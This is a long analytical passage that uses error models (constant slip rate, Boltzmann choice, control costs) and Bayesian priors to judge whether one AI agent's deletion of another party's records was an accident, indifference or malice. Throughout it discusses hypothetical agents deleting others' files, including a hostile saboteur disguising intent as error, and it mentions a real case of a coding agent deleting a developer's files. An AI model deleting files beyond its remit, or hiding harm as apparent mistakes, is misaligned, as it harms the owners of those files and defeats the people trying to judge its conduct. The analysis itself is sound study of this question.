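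An agent's choices can show how it weighs one thing against another. If the retailer's agent regularly gives up storage space to spare the carrier's records, the observer can work out how much space it would give up per record. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023) accordingly write the formula without a separate precision in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*. Each kind of outcome, such as money or time, has a single coefficient that combines how much it matters with how reliably the agent acts on it. A precision of 1 has no meaning without a unit of value, so an observer who takes a precision from another setting must also use that setting's units.

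### Many ways to go wrong

Adding bad acts to the list increases an agent's total error under Boltzmann choice. Suppose one act is best and m others each have a loss of 5. At precision 1, the agent errs with probability

$$\frac{m\,e^{-5}}{1+m\,e^{-5}}$$

which is 0.0067 with one bad act, 0.06 with ten, 0.40 with a hundred and 0.87 with a thousand. An agent that is very reliable when it has two options can be hopeless when it has a thousand, although every mistake is as costly as before. Under epsilon-greedy choice, by contrast, the total error never exceeds ε. For an observer interested in one particular mistake, Boltzmann choice is less troublesome as long as the total error is small. Going from one bad act to ten changes the probability of any given one only from 0.0067 to 0.0063.

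Still, the list matters. If the observer counts two spellings of the same path as separate acts, the odds of deleting what it leads to double. Economists know this as the duplication problem. One remedy is to give each act a prior weight, q(a), that reflects how likely the agent would be to take it if it paid no attention to values:

$$P(a) = \frac{q(a)\,e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b q(b)\,e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

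*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) attributes this approach to Ortega and Braun, who penalize the agent for departing from its prior weights instead of from uniform randomness. Two descriptions of the same path can then share a single prior weight. According to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), the ordinary formula is the special case in which the acts are interchangeable before the agent learns anything about its situation.

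Acts on a computer are rarely interchangeable in this sense. If the retailer's agent opens the archive's folder fifty times a day and another folder once a month, it is more likely to type the archive's path out of habit. The prior weight then counteracts the effect of the stakes. At precision 1, a prior weight fifty times as large offsets about 4 units of loss.

### Errors that depend on more than the loss

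Boltzmann choice assumes that a loss of 1 is equally easy to overlook whether the agent is choosing between 0 and 1 or between 100 and 101. Ke drops this assumption. In his consistent-mistakes model, a propensity function φ converts the value of each act into a tendency to choose it:

$$P(a) = \frac{\varphi(V(a))}{\sum_b \varphi(V(b))}$$

The function φ can take many forms, provided it is positive and increasing. Ke measures error-proneness as φ/φ′, the propensity divided by its rate of increase. If this ratio is constant, φ is exponential and the model is Boltzmann choice, with error-proneness equal to 1/β. If φ(V) = V², error-proneness is V/2, so the agent becomes more error-prone as its options improve. It picks the worse of two acts one time in five when they are worth 1 and 2, but almost half the time when they are worth 101 and 102.

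This would mean that the carrier can't judge how likely a mistake was from the loss alone. When all its options are good, a retailer's agent could make mistakes that it would avoid on a night with few good options, even if the loss were the same.

To test whether error-proneness is constant, Ke gave about 50 doctoral students in each of two years two choices between lotteries. The first choice was between an 11% chance of a million dollars and a 10% chance of five million. The second added an 89% chance of a million to both options, so the safer one paid a million for certain. This raises the value of both options equally, so Boltzmann choice predicts that the same share of students will take the riskier option each time. About 45% took it in the first choice and about 35% in the second.

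That is some evidence against a constant ratio, though ten percentage points of 50 students is only five people. Within Ke's model, the students' choices were also closer to random when the options were worse, whereas Ke suggests it is plausible that better options make people more error-prone.

### Why an exponential?

Critics of Boltzmann choice say that modellers use the exponential because it is convenient. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, agrees that the usual derivations assume a functional form. One assumes that the noise has a Gumbel distribution, and another assumes that Shannon entropy measures the cost of information, although it is only one of a large family of entropy measures. The control-cost derivation is open to the same complaint, since van Damme and Weibull's agent also expends effort to avoid errors, yet its error probability falls far more slowly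 than an exponential as the stakes rise.

Breitmoser derives the formula from three conditions on behaviour. The relative odds of two acts must not depend on what else is available, adding the same amount to every value must change nothing, and only the values of the acts may affect the odds. Together these mean that raising two values by the same amount must multiply both propensities by the same factor, and only an exponential does that. But he reports that typical experiments violate the third condition, because labels, the order of options and the range of values in the setting also affect choices.

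If he weakens the condition to allow for that range, he gets contextual logit, in which precision is inversely proportional to the difference between the best and worst values in the setting. Stakes then affect error rates only relative to that difference. The retailer's agent would still delete the archive by mistake less often than a scratch file in the same store. But if everything in the store became a thousand times more valuable, the agent's error rates would stay the same, as they do in a model with a constant rate.

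Sandomirskiy and colleagues instead start by requiring that a model predict the same behaviour in one choice whether or not the modeller includes a second, unrelated choice. Boltzmann choice meets this condition because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the probability of a combined choice is the product of the probabilities of its parts. They also require that a better act be at least as likely as a worse one and that tiny changes in outcomes change behaviour only slightly. Normal noise cannot meet all three conditions, and neither can epsilon-greedy choice, in which an act's probability jumps as soon as the act becomes slightly better than the alternative.

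The rules that do meet them are Boltzmann choice and averages of Boltzmann choice over different coefficients. The averages weaken the case for a steep decline. If the retailer's agent is equally likely to have a precision of 1 or 0.1, the probability that it makes an error with a loss of 20 is about 0.06, compared with 0.000000002 if its precision were known to be 1. Nearly all of that 0.06 comes from the possibility that the precision is 0.1. If the possible precisions extend down to zero, the average probability can fall as slowly as one over the loss, as it does with the logarithmic cost. So even if every agent follows the exponential exactly, a carrier that doesn't know how precise its neighbour is should expect costly errors to be much more common than a typical precision would suggest.

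## When does each model call a rare, severe harm an accident?

The carrier's verdict on the deletion depends on which of these models it uses, and an example with illustrative numbers shows how much. Before the deletion, the carrier thought its neighbour, the retailer's agent, had a one in 1,000 chance of being hostile and was otherwise caring. On the night in question, the agent can either delete the carrier's records or leave them alone. A hostile agent gains 3 units from deleting them, while a caring agent loses L. The caring agent counts each unit of harm to the carrier as one unit of loss, so L is larger when the records are more valuable. For now, we assume there are only these two kinds of agent, so a deletion is an accident if the agent is caring and intentional if it is hostile.

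Take a constant slip rate of 1 in 100 first. A caring agent deletes the records with probability 0.01, and a hostile agent, which can slip too, deletes them with probability 0.99. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{accident} \mid \text{deletion}) = \frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 0.91$$

Out of 100,000 neighbours like this one, 99,900 are caring and 100 are hostile. Of the caring neighbours, 999 delete the records by mistake, and 99 of the hostile ones delete them on purpose. About 91% of the deletions are therefore accidents, and the calculation does not use L.

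With Boltzmann choice at precision 1, a hostile neighbour deletes the records with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95, and a caring neighbour does so with probability 1/(1 + e^L), where L is the loss. At a loss of 5, about 669 of the 99,900 caring neighbours and 95 hostile ones delete the records, so a deletion is 88% likely to be an accident. At a loss of 10, four or five caring neighbours make the mistake, and the probability of an accident falls to 4.5%.

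The table adds van Damme and Weibull's model with a logarithmic control cost, in which the error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the loss. The weight on the control cost is again set so that the model gives the same error rate as Boltzmann choice at a loss of 2.

| Loss to a caring agent | Constant rate | Errors fall as one over the loss | Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
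| 5 | 91% | 98% | 88% |
| 7 | 91% | 98% | 49% |
| 10 | 91% | 97% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 91% | 94% | 0.0002% |
| 98 | 91% | 75% | practically 0 |

The fully caring agent in the first example would have suffered a loss of 98. At that loss, two of the three models still favour an accident, although one of those two is stakes-sensitive. Below a loss of about 4.6, Boltzmann choice makes errors more common than 1 in 100, so it favours an accident more strongly than the constant rate does for these small harms.

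### The flip point

Let h be the prior chance that the agent is hostile, q the probability that a hostile agent deletes the records, and e(L) the probability that a caring agent deletes them by mistake. An accident is the more likely explanation as long as

$$(1-h)\,e(L) > h\,q$$

For Boltzmann choice, e(L) = 1/(1 + e^{βL}). Setting the two sides equal and solving for L gives the loss at which the verdict flips:

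$$L^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h\,q}-1\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta G}}$$

where G is the hostile agent's gain. With the carrier's numbers, L* is 6.95. If hostility is rare and a hostile agent nearly always acts on it, the formula is close to ln(1/h)/β, so the flip point depends mainly on how much the observer trusted its neighbour and how precise it thinks agents are.

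The hostile agent's gain from the deletion has little effect on the flip point. If the agent gained nothing, it would be equally likely to delete or not, and the flip point would be 7.6. If it gained an enormous amount, the flip point would be 6.9. This helps the carrier, which has little idea how much a saboteur would gain.

With a constant error rate, the condition does not depend on the loss L, so the verdict is the same at every loss. With the logarithmic control cost, the verdict flips at a loss of about 295, more than forty times as high as for Boltzmann choice.

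Some game theorists use a rule, the D1 criterion of Banks and Sobel, that would judge the retailer's agent hostile at any positive loss. It applies to signalling games, in which one player's act can reveal its type. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that under D1, an observer who sees an act that nobody was expected to take attributes it to the type most likely to benefit. If type A would strictly gain from the act under every response that would let type B at least break even, the observer disregards type B. A caring agent does not gain from the deletion however the carrier responds, while a hostile one gains if the carrier simply restores the files. The observer therefore concludes that its neighbour is hostile, no matter how rare hostile agents are. As precision increases, L* shrinks to zero, so Boltzmann choice approaches the same verdict. D1 suits players who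 never err, so it is a poor fit for software that can mistake a folder of pointers for a folder of files.

### Severity as evidence

A fact counts as evidence of intent if it is more probable when the agent meant harm than when it did not. To see how severity enters, take logarithms of the odds of an accident. With Boltzmann choice, and a loss of more than a few units,

$$\ln(\text{odds of an accident}) \approx \ln\frac{1-h}{h} - \beta L - \ln q$$

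The first term, the carrier's prior trust, is 6.9. In the stakes-sensitive model at precision 1, each unit of loss subtracts 1 from it, so a loss of about 7 cancels it. In the stakes-insensitive model, with a constant slip rate of 1 in 100, the deletion subtracts 4.6 whether the agent deleted an empty folder or the whole archive. That leaves 2.3, or odds of about 10 to 1 for an accident. The deletion is evidence against the retailer's agent in both models, but the size of the damage adds to that evidence only in the stakes-sensitive one.

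The constant-rate result assumes that there was only one thing to delete. Suppose instead that there are ten folders, a slip is equally likely to delete any of them, and a hostile agent aims for the most valuable one. A caring agent deletes that folder by mistake with probability 0.001, which makes an accident and an attack about equally likely. If one of the other nine folders is deleted instead, an accident is almost certain, since even a hostile agent would have deleted it only by slipping. So an observer who assumes a constant rate can still learn from which folder was deleted. But only the ranking of the folders matters, so the verdict would be the same whether the most valuable folder were worth slightly more than the others or a thousand times more.

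The dispute between the carrier's engineer and the colleague resembles an argument about Hanlon's Razor, the maxim "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity". Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, interpret the maxim as a presumption that evidence can overturn. This presumption corresponds to high prior odds of an accident, and the engineer and the colleague disagree about what "adequately" means. With Boltzmann choice, stupidity is an adequate explanation only for losses below about 7, while with a constant error rate the size of the loss doesn't affect whether it is adequate.

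Ballantyne and Ditto also doubt that the maxim makes judgments more accurate in general. It does so only where errors are more common than bad motives, and it leaves its user vulnerable to people who disguise bad motives as incompetence. The carrier is especially vulnerable if it assumes a constant rate, because a saboteur could then destroy the archive without looking any guiltier than if it had destroyed a scratch file.

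People judge severe harms more harshly, but this does not show that they use a stakes-sensitive error model. *To blame is human* (2022), a review of research on large-scale crises, found a small positive relationship between severity and blame in most studies. Treating severity as evidence of intent would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations, since people also blame others for unintended harm. According to *Which Matters More*, people are more forgiving of unintentional acts that cause mild injuries than of those that cause severe ones. Severity can't be serving as evidence of intent in that case, because the act is already known to be unintentional.

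### When willing agents are rarer too

So far the prior chance of hostility has been 1 in 1,000 however much damage was possible. This is probably wrong. An agent that would delete a competitor's scratch folder might draw the line at its archive, so agents willing to do great harm should be rarer than agents willing to do a little. Suppose their share falls exponentially with the loss, at a rate γ:

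$$h(L) = h_0\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

At losses of more than a few units, Boltzmann choice then gives

$$\text{odds of an accident} \approx \frac{1}{h_0\,q}\,e^{(\gamma-\beta)L}$$

Both explanations become less likely as the loss grows, and the verdict moves towards intent only if β is greater than γ, meaning that errors become rare faster than willing agents do. With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, the flip point doubles to about 14, so losses of 10 and 20 lead to the same verdicts as losses of 5 and 10 did before. If the two rates are equal, the odds settle at about 1,050 to 1 in favour of an accident, and the verdict never flips. If γ is greater than β, the carrier should become more confident that the deletion was an accident as the damage gets worse.

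The same happens whenever the error rate is constant and the prior falls as the loss grows. With γ at 0.5 and a slip rate of 1 in 100, the probability of an accident rises from 91% for a worthless folder to 99.9% at a loss of 10. The colleague who blames one wrong character could therefore cite the severity of the damage in the agent's defence, arguing that hardly anyone would do such a thing on purpose. The engineer's remark that nobody wipes 40,000 records by mistake is a good reply only if, as the loss grows, mistakes become rare faster than sabotage does.

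How fast the share of willing agents falls is an empirical question, but a rule from evolutionary psychology limits the possibilities. According to *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form*, an article on cyberaggression, a person does something that harms you when

$$\text{benefit to them} > \text{welfare-tradeoff ratio} \times \text{cost to you}$$

The welfare-tradeoff ratio is how much an agent values your welfare relative to their own. It is positive for caring agents, zero for indifferent ones and negative for hostile ones. For example, someone who takes the last seat on a bus values your rest less than their own.

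If the retailer's agent would gain 2 from a deletion that harms the carrier by 20, it goes ahead if its ratio is below 0.1. If the harm is 200, the ratio must be below 0.01, so greater harm does require a less caring agent. But if agents' ratios are spread evenly just above zero, ten times the harm leaves a tenth as many agents who care a little and would still go ahead. Their number falls much more slowly than an exponential, and about as fast as errors fall with the logarithmic control cost.

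An agent with a ratio of zero or less remains willing however large the carrier's loss, so the prior never falls below the share of such agents in the population. If the probability of error keeps falling towards zero as the loss grows, it eventually drops below that share, and the verdict then goes against the retailer's agent. On this account, the engineer is right about sufficiently severe harms even if errors fall only in inverse proportion to the loss, and only a constant error rate avoids this conclusion.

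The rule leaves out fear of reprisal. A hostile agent may avoid a spectacular attack because the carrier would respond, which reduces q, the probability that the agent acts on its hostility. Only the product of h and q matters to the verdict, so restraint among hostile agents has the same effect as having fewer of them. If restraint increases fast enough as the harm grows, there is no floor.

### The agent that did not care

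Agents with a ratio of exactly zero change what the verdict means. Suppose the carrier puts the chance that its neighbour is indifferent at 1 in 100, ten times the chance that it is hostile. As in the first example, deleting the records frees space worth 2 to an indifferent agent and is no error. At precision 1 it deletes the records with probability 0.88. The probabilities after a deletion are now:

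| Error model and loss to a caring agent | Caring, by accident | Indifferent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, any loss | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Boltzmann choice, loss of 2 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Boltzmann choice, loss of 5 | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| Boltzmann choice, loss of 10 | 0.5% | 90% | 10% |

With Boltzmann choice, the verdict now changes from "accident" at a loss of 4.6 instead of 7, but mostly to "did not care". Indifference is about nine times as likely as hostility at every loss, because the loss to a caring agent does not affect how an indifferent or a hostile agent behaves. Severity is evidence that the agent did not care about the carrier, but hardly any evidence that it wished the carrier harm. An observer who considers only caring and hostile agents will therefore mistake indifference for hostility.

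To distinguish indifference from malice, the carrier can ask what an indifferent agent would have gained from the deletion. Suppose the carrier's records were on a separate disk, so that deleting them freed no space the retailer could use and took effort worth 1 unit. Deleting them would then be an error even for an indifferent agent. The loss would be only 1, and an agent with a precision of 1 makes an error of that size 27% of the time. If the loss to a caring agent is 10, the probability that the deletion was an accident is now 74%, up from 0.5%. Nearly all of that 74% comes from indifferent agents, and the chance that the retailer is caring is still only about 1%.

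A stakes-sensitive observer therefore can't infer that the deletion was deliberate just because no caring agent would make such a costly mistake. The mistake may have been costly only to the carrier, and the neighbour may not care about the carrier. If so, whether the deletion was an accident matters less than it might seem, because an indifferent neighbour has no reason to take more care next time.

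Some models of inference consider only indifference and leave out hostility. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that observe one another and infer whether each is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator. A reciprocator values another agent's payoff to the extent that it believes that agent is also a reciprocator. None of the agents enjoys doing harm. The observer assumes a constant error rate, so if Alice could pay 1 to give Bob 3 and keeps her money, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish, as he would if she had withheld 300. If Bob had just refused to give her anything, he also considers that she may be reciprocating. The carrier should likewise check whether its own agent recently did something to the retailer's files.

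Lawyers and philosophers separate the same cases by asking whether the agent intended the act and whether it intended the outcome, a distinction drawn in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). An agent whose command went astray intended neither. The indifferent agent intended the act but not the harm, which was a side effect, and the hostile agent intended both. The indifferent agent may still have intended part of the outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* counts an outcome as intended if the agent needed it as a means to its goal. If the agent deleted the records to make room, it intended them to be off the disk but did not intend the carrier to be without them.

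Criminal law does not excuse an indifferent agent merely because the harm was a side effect. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) discusses a bomber who destroys a passenger plane for the insurance money and says he never aimed to kill anyone on board. The paper proposes that an outcome is obliquely intended if it is sufficiently probable when the agent achieves what it intended. If deleting the records freed the space, it was also certain to destroy them, so their loss would qualify. This definition doesn't refer to the agent's values, so the carrier could apply it without estimating how much weight its neighbour gives to harm. The carrier would still have to establish that the neighbour chose the act and for what purpose.

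*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes a legal hierarchy of states of mind, with direct intent above recklessness and strict liability, which requires only proof of harm, at the bottom. Anyone who acts with direct intent also meets the standard for recklessness. This suits the carrier's evidence, because severity can rule out a caring agent but can't distinguish an indifferent one from a hostile one. Either of those would presumably count as at least reckless if it foresaw the damage and went ahead.

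Ordinary usage distinguishes indifference from malice less carefully. Ballantyne and Ditto include lack of empathy under "malice", so on their reading of the maxim the indifferent agent is malicious. They also cite experiments by Joshua Knobe and others in which people judged the same act to be more intentional when its side effect was bad than when it was good. If the carrier's staff say that the retailer's agent "meant it", they may mean only that it knew about the harm and did not care.

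### How sensitive the verdicts are

The next table returns to the case with only caring and hostile agents and changes one number at a time. Precisions of 0.2 and 2 are the values Goeree and colleagues use to illustrate the Boltzmann formula.

| Change | Constant rate: probability of an accident | Boltzmann choice: loss at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 7.0 |
| Prior chance of hostility 1 in 100 | 50% | 4.6 |
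| Prior chance of hostility 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 9.3 |
| Slip rate 1 in 1,000 | 50% | no effect |
| Slip rate 1 in 10,000 | 9% | no effect |
| Precision 0.2 | no effect | 37 |
| Precision 2 | no effect | 3.5 |
| Hostile agent acts only one night in ten | 99% | 9.2 |

If the slip rate is constant, the odds that a harm was an accident depend on the ratio of the slip rate to the prior chance of hostility, so a tenfold error in either changes the odds tenfold. Neither is easy to estimate, because both describe rare events.

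With Boltzmann choice, a tenfold error in the prior moves the flip point by only 2.3 units. The shift is small because the model goes from near certainty of an accident to near certainty of intent over a narrow range of losses. Within that range, the prior still matters a lot. At a loss of 8, the probability of an accident is 26% with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 78% with a prior of 1 in 10,000. With the logarithmic control cost, the flip point is proportional to the prior odds, so the same change in the prior moves it from 295 to about 2,950.

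Precision matters more, since halving it roughly doubles the flip point. Researchers who fit such models to people often treat precision as unknown. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), an observer starts with a bell-shaped prior over how self-interested, altruistic, envious and guilt-prone people are, and updates it after each choice. The model also has a prior for the softmax temperature, which is one over the precision, and allows the average temperature to lie anywhere from 0.02 to 4. In the carrier's example, that range would put the flip point anywhere between 0.14 and 29.

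The weight that a caring agent gives to harm has the same effect as precision. If the retailer's agent counts each unit of harm as half a unit of loss, the verdict changes at a harm of 14 instead of 7. The carrier sees only the harm, so to apply the formula it needs to know the product of weight and precision, which it can have observed only in cases where less was at stake.

The prior also depends on who is judging. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared how people and language models explain the behaviour of an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports it or keeps quiet. People mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what the employee did. Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers.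 When the employee in the story had a grudge against the colleagues, the model mentioned one in 55% to 93% of its answers.

Reporting misconduct is very different from deleting files, so the carrier can't use these percentages as priors. But if the carrier's agent runs on a language model and starts with a tenth of its engineers' suspicion, it will disagree with them about deletions with losses between 7.0 and 9.3, even though they all use the same error model and read the same log.

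The prior and the slip rate may also be connected, so an observer who expects more slips may forgive less, although the table suggests it should forgive more. In Mahadew and Shock's simulations, each agent learns from noisy play how likely its partner is to cooperate on purpose, and more slips lower that estimate. After 500 rounds against a copy of itself, when both had meant to cooperate, an agent expected its partner to mean to cooperate again with probability 0.954 at a 5% slip rate and 0.907 at 10%. These estimates are just above the 0.95 and 0.90 needed to forgive a defection, so the agent thought a slip only about 52% likely in both cases. At a 15% slip rate the estimate was only 0.761, below the required 0.85, and the agent blamed its partner for defections that it would have forgiven when slips were rarer.

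## Does it matter whether the error was in carrying out the act or in choosing it?

The calculations so far used a single probability that a caring agent would delete the records by mistake, whatever the cause. The agent could have meant to delete something else (an execution slip), or it could have chosen to delete those records, perhaps thinking they were its own old copies (a decision error). Modellers often give slips a constant rate and make decision errors depend on value. Alanqary and colleagues, for example, use a fixed slip rate for moves and a Boltzmann rule in the search for a plan. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, similarly model darts players and baseball pitchers by adding the same random noise to every throw and using Boltzmann choice for where the player aims.

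Nothing forces this pairing. Either kind of error can depend on the stakes or not.

| | Same rate at any stakes | Lower rate at higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Execution slip | A network link garbles one file number in a thousand | An agent that knows its aim is poor stays well clear of valuable files |
| Decision error | An agent is certain that the carrier's records are its own | An agent compares its options hastily, and overlooks small differences more often than large ones |

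### Keeping a safety margin

A person with shaky hands puts a full glass down well away from the edge of the table. Their hands shake as much as ever, but the glass rarely falls.

Suppose the retailer's agent clears the shared store by date. Files dated before 1 March belong to the retailer and later ones to the carrier. The agent chooses a cutoff and the command deletes everything before it, but because of clock and time-zone faults the real cutoff misses the chosen one by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the real cutoff falls after 1 March, some of the carrier's records are gone and the agent suffers a loss of S, the stakes. The agent can choose a cutoff m days early to be safe, but each day of margin leaves old files on the disk, at a cost of c. It does best by minimising

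$$c\,m + S\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where the bracket is the probability that the error exceeds the margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)=\frac{c\,\sigma}{S}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Higher stakes therefore push the agent further out along the tail of the curve, where the probability of a slip is approximately

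$$P(\text{slip}) \approx \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{m\,S}$$

The best margin m grows very slowly as the stakes rise, so the slip probability is roughly inversely proportional to the stakes. The exact figures for σ = c = 1 are as follows.

| Stakes | Best margin (days) | Probability of a slip | Expected loss from slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.0033 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.00027 | 0.27 |
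| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.000023 | 0.23 |

When the stakes rise from 100 to 10,000, slips become about 140 times rarer, although clock faults are as common as before and the margin is only 50% wider. A logarithmic control cost produces a similar decline, but here the agent's cost comes from keeping its distance from the danger rather than from acting steadily.

At stakes below about 2.5, the agent does best with no margin, so it overruns the boundary half the time. An indifferent agent is always in this position, however much the records matter to the carrier. So even if the carrier could prove that the deletion was a slip, the slip would still be evidence about its neighbour's values. Suppose the stakes are 100 and the carrier is 99% sure that its neighbour is caring rather than indifferent. A caring agent overruns with probability 0.0033 and an indifferent one with probability 0.5, so after one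 overrun the carrier should be only about 40% sure that its neighbour is caring.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows how unreliable its commands are. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera assume the same of their players, but note that people may not always know their own execution error. If the retailer's agent believes that σ is 1 when it is really 2, its margins are too narrow. At stakes of 100, it slips about 9% of the time, compared with 0.7% if its belief were correct. At stakes of 10,000, it slips 2% of the time, compared with 0.005%. The overconfident agent still takes more care when more is at stake, but the extra care reduces its slips by a much smaller factor.

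A baseball pitcher's best target shifts with accuracy in the same way. In Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's model, accurate pitchers have different best targets for different pitches, but once a pitcher's throws scatter with a standard deviation of more than a foot, the best target is nearly always close to the middle of the strike zone. An agent that deletes files by path has no such middle to aim for, because one wrong character can point to an unrelated file. It needs another kind of margin, such as moving files to a recycle bin and erasing them a week later.

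### When the agent does not know what it stands to lose

Boltzmann choice makes serious errors rare only if the agent knows that they are serious. In the first example, a fully caring agent valued clearing its own files at 10 and deleting the carrier's records as well at −88, a loss of 98. Suppose this agent is certain that the extra records are old duplicates of the retailer's own. It then values deleting them as well at 12, because that frees more space. At precision 1 it deletes them with probability 0.88, whereas an agent that knew the truth would do so less than once in 10⁴² choices. Raising the precision to 2 increases the probability to 0.98, because the agent follows its mistaken values more reliably.

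If a caring agent holds this false belief with probability f, then its overall chance of deleting the records by mistake is

$$e(L) = \frac{1-f}{1+e^{\beta L}} + \frac{f}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

The first term covers an agent that knows whose records they are, and it approaches zero as the loss grows. The second covers the mistaken agent and does not depend on the loss, so the error rate cannot fall below that term.

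The carrier example earlier assumed a prior chance of hostility of 1 in 1,000 and a gain of 3 for a hostile agent. With those numbers, Boltzmann choice on its own made an accident practically impossible at a loss of 98. If caring agents hold the false belief one night in 1,000, the probability of an accident is 48%, even if the records are ten times as valuable. The probability is 90% if they hold it one night in 100, and 8% if they hold it one night in 10,000. For severe harms, the observer therefore needs to know how often agents are wrong about the facts, and the precision of their choices hardly matters.

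Even a small doubt changes this. If the agent thinks there is a probability r that the records are the carrier's, it expects deleting them to do 100r units of harm, so deleting them looks worse than leaving them once r exceeds 2%. If the records were worth a hundred times as much, a doubt of 0.02% would be enough. In effect, the agent responds to the stakes multiplied by its doubt.

An agent with some doubt can also check before it deletes, and it has more reason to check when more might be at stake. The rate of false beliefs can then fall as the stakes rise, like the rate of slips. But an agent that is certain sees no reason to check. In the Claude Code case, the agent mistook pointers to a developer's working files for ordinary folders. A model that assumes careful choice would have predicted almost no risk to files that valuable.

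### One plan or several slips

A harmful act often takes several steps, and the number of steps helps to distinguish a slip from a mistaken plan. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves the house without their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might see that step as a slip. If they reach the bus stop before turning back, they probably forgot the keys when they set out.

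Let ε be the probability of a slip that produces a given wrong step, and π the probability of a mistaken plan that includes all of them. Then k wrong steps in a row have probability

$$\varepsilon^k \ \text{ if each was a slip}, \qquad \pi\,(1-\varepsilon)^k \ \text{ if one mistaken plan led to them all}$$

Suppose the chance of a slip at each step (ε) is 5% and the chance that the agent's plan is mistaken (π) is 1 in 1,000. A single wrong step is then about 50 times as likely to be a slip as the result of a mistaken plan. After three wrong steps in a row, a mistaken plan is about 7 times as likely as three slips, and after five it is about 2,500 times as likely as five slips.

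Suppose the log shows that the retailer's agent removed the write protection from the carrier's records, deleted them and then emptied the recycle bin. The carrier's engineer could fairly rule out a slip and conclude that the agent meant to delete the files, but not that it meant any harm. A single plan, whether hostile or mistaken, could produce all three steps, so the number of steps doesn't affect the odds between the two.

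The odds that the agent was well-meaning do change if it had chances to notice its mistake. Suppose the recycle bin displayed the carrier's name on every file, and a well-meaning agent would notice this and stop nine times out of ten. A hostile agent would carry on regardless, so emptying the bin cuts the odds that the agent was well-meaning to a tenth of what they were. Ignoring a second warning of the same quality would cut them to a hundredth. Forty further deletions without any warning would not change them.

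### How people interpret mistaken plans

Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people separate these kinds of error. The simulated agent in their model can make errors in its goal, its plan or its actions. At each step it has a small fixed chance of swapping its goal for a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to build, and it may later swap back. It plans like the agent in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which looks a limited distance ahead, carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again. How far it looks is random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The earlier agent always carried out the steps it had planned, and Alanqary and colleagues added the action errors and goal swaps.

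The agent searches for a plan using a Boltzmann rule, so the longer a route seems, the less likely the agent is to explore it. But it estimates the remaining distance as if there were no locked doors. In a maze where each key can be used only once, the agent therefore avoids long detours fairly well but can easily waste a key it will need. The rule makes errors rarer the worse they seem, but the agent's estimate doesn't account for wasting a key, which is the most serious error in the maze.

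The first experiment was the gem search described earlier, in a maze of this kind. The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18. Each watched 16 animations, which paused at intervals so that participants could choose the gem or gems the figure most likely wanted. Participants earned more when they had placed more probability on the right gem. The full model's inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.87.

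In one animation, the figure wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting two others it could have reached, and gets permanently stuck at the second. People inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. The full model made the same inference. A standard Boltzmann observer, which computes the true value of every position in advance, assigned less probability to the red gem at that moment and more to the yellow one, the only gem the figure could still reach without a key.

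The Boltzmann observer makes the same inference as the carrier's engineer. Opening that door ruins any chance of getting the red gem, and an agent that wanted the gem would almost never do that, so the observer concludes that the agent must want something else. It reached this conclusion even at the precision that best matched people's judgments overall, which was the lowest the researchers tried. Lowering the precision makes every error more likely, but it doesn't represent an agent that fails to foresee the second door.

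The second experiment used the lettered blocks described earlier. The researchers recruited 32 participants and analysed data from 27. The full model correlated with the participants' judgments at 0.86. The Boltzmann observer also did well when the agent had planned badly, which the researchers attribute to how brief those mistakes were. The agent had to undo only one or two moves, which an observer can explain as slips.

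An observer that leaves out one kind of error can overestimate how often an agent slips. In the full model, the best-fitting slip rate for the blocks was 5%. Removing either planning mistakes or confused goals raised it to 20%, the highest value the researchers tried, because the simpler models counted bad plans or misspellings as clumsiness. The carrier would make the same mistake if it blamed typing errors for every wrong deletion.

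People can draw the right conclusion without naming the error. When asked about the last two animations, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips in action only 20% of the time. The mistakes in both experiments harmed only the figure that made them, so the results don't show whether people are as ready to see a bad plan behind a serious harm to someone else.

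### Estimating both skills from one record

With a longer record, an observer could try to measure how often its neighbour slips and how often it chooses badly. The main difficulty, as Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2019) explain in *Bayesian Execution Skill Estimation*, is that an observer sees where a dart landed but not where the player aimed. If the player picks targets at random, the observer cannot tell how much of the scatter comes from an unsteady hand and how much from the choice of target.

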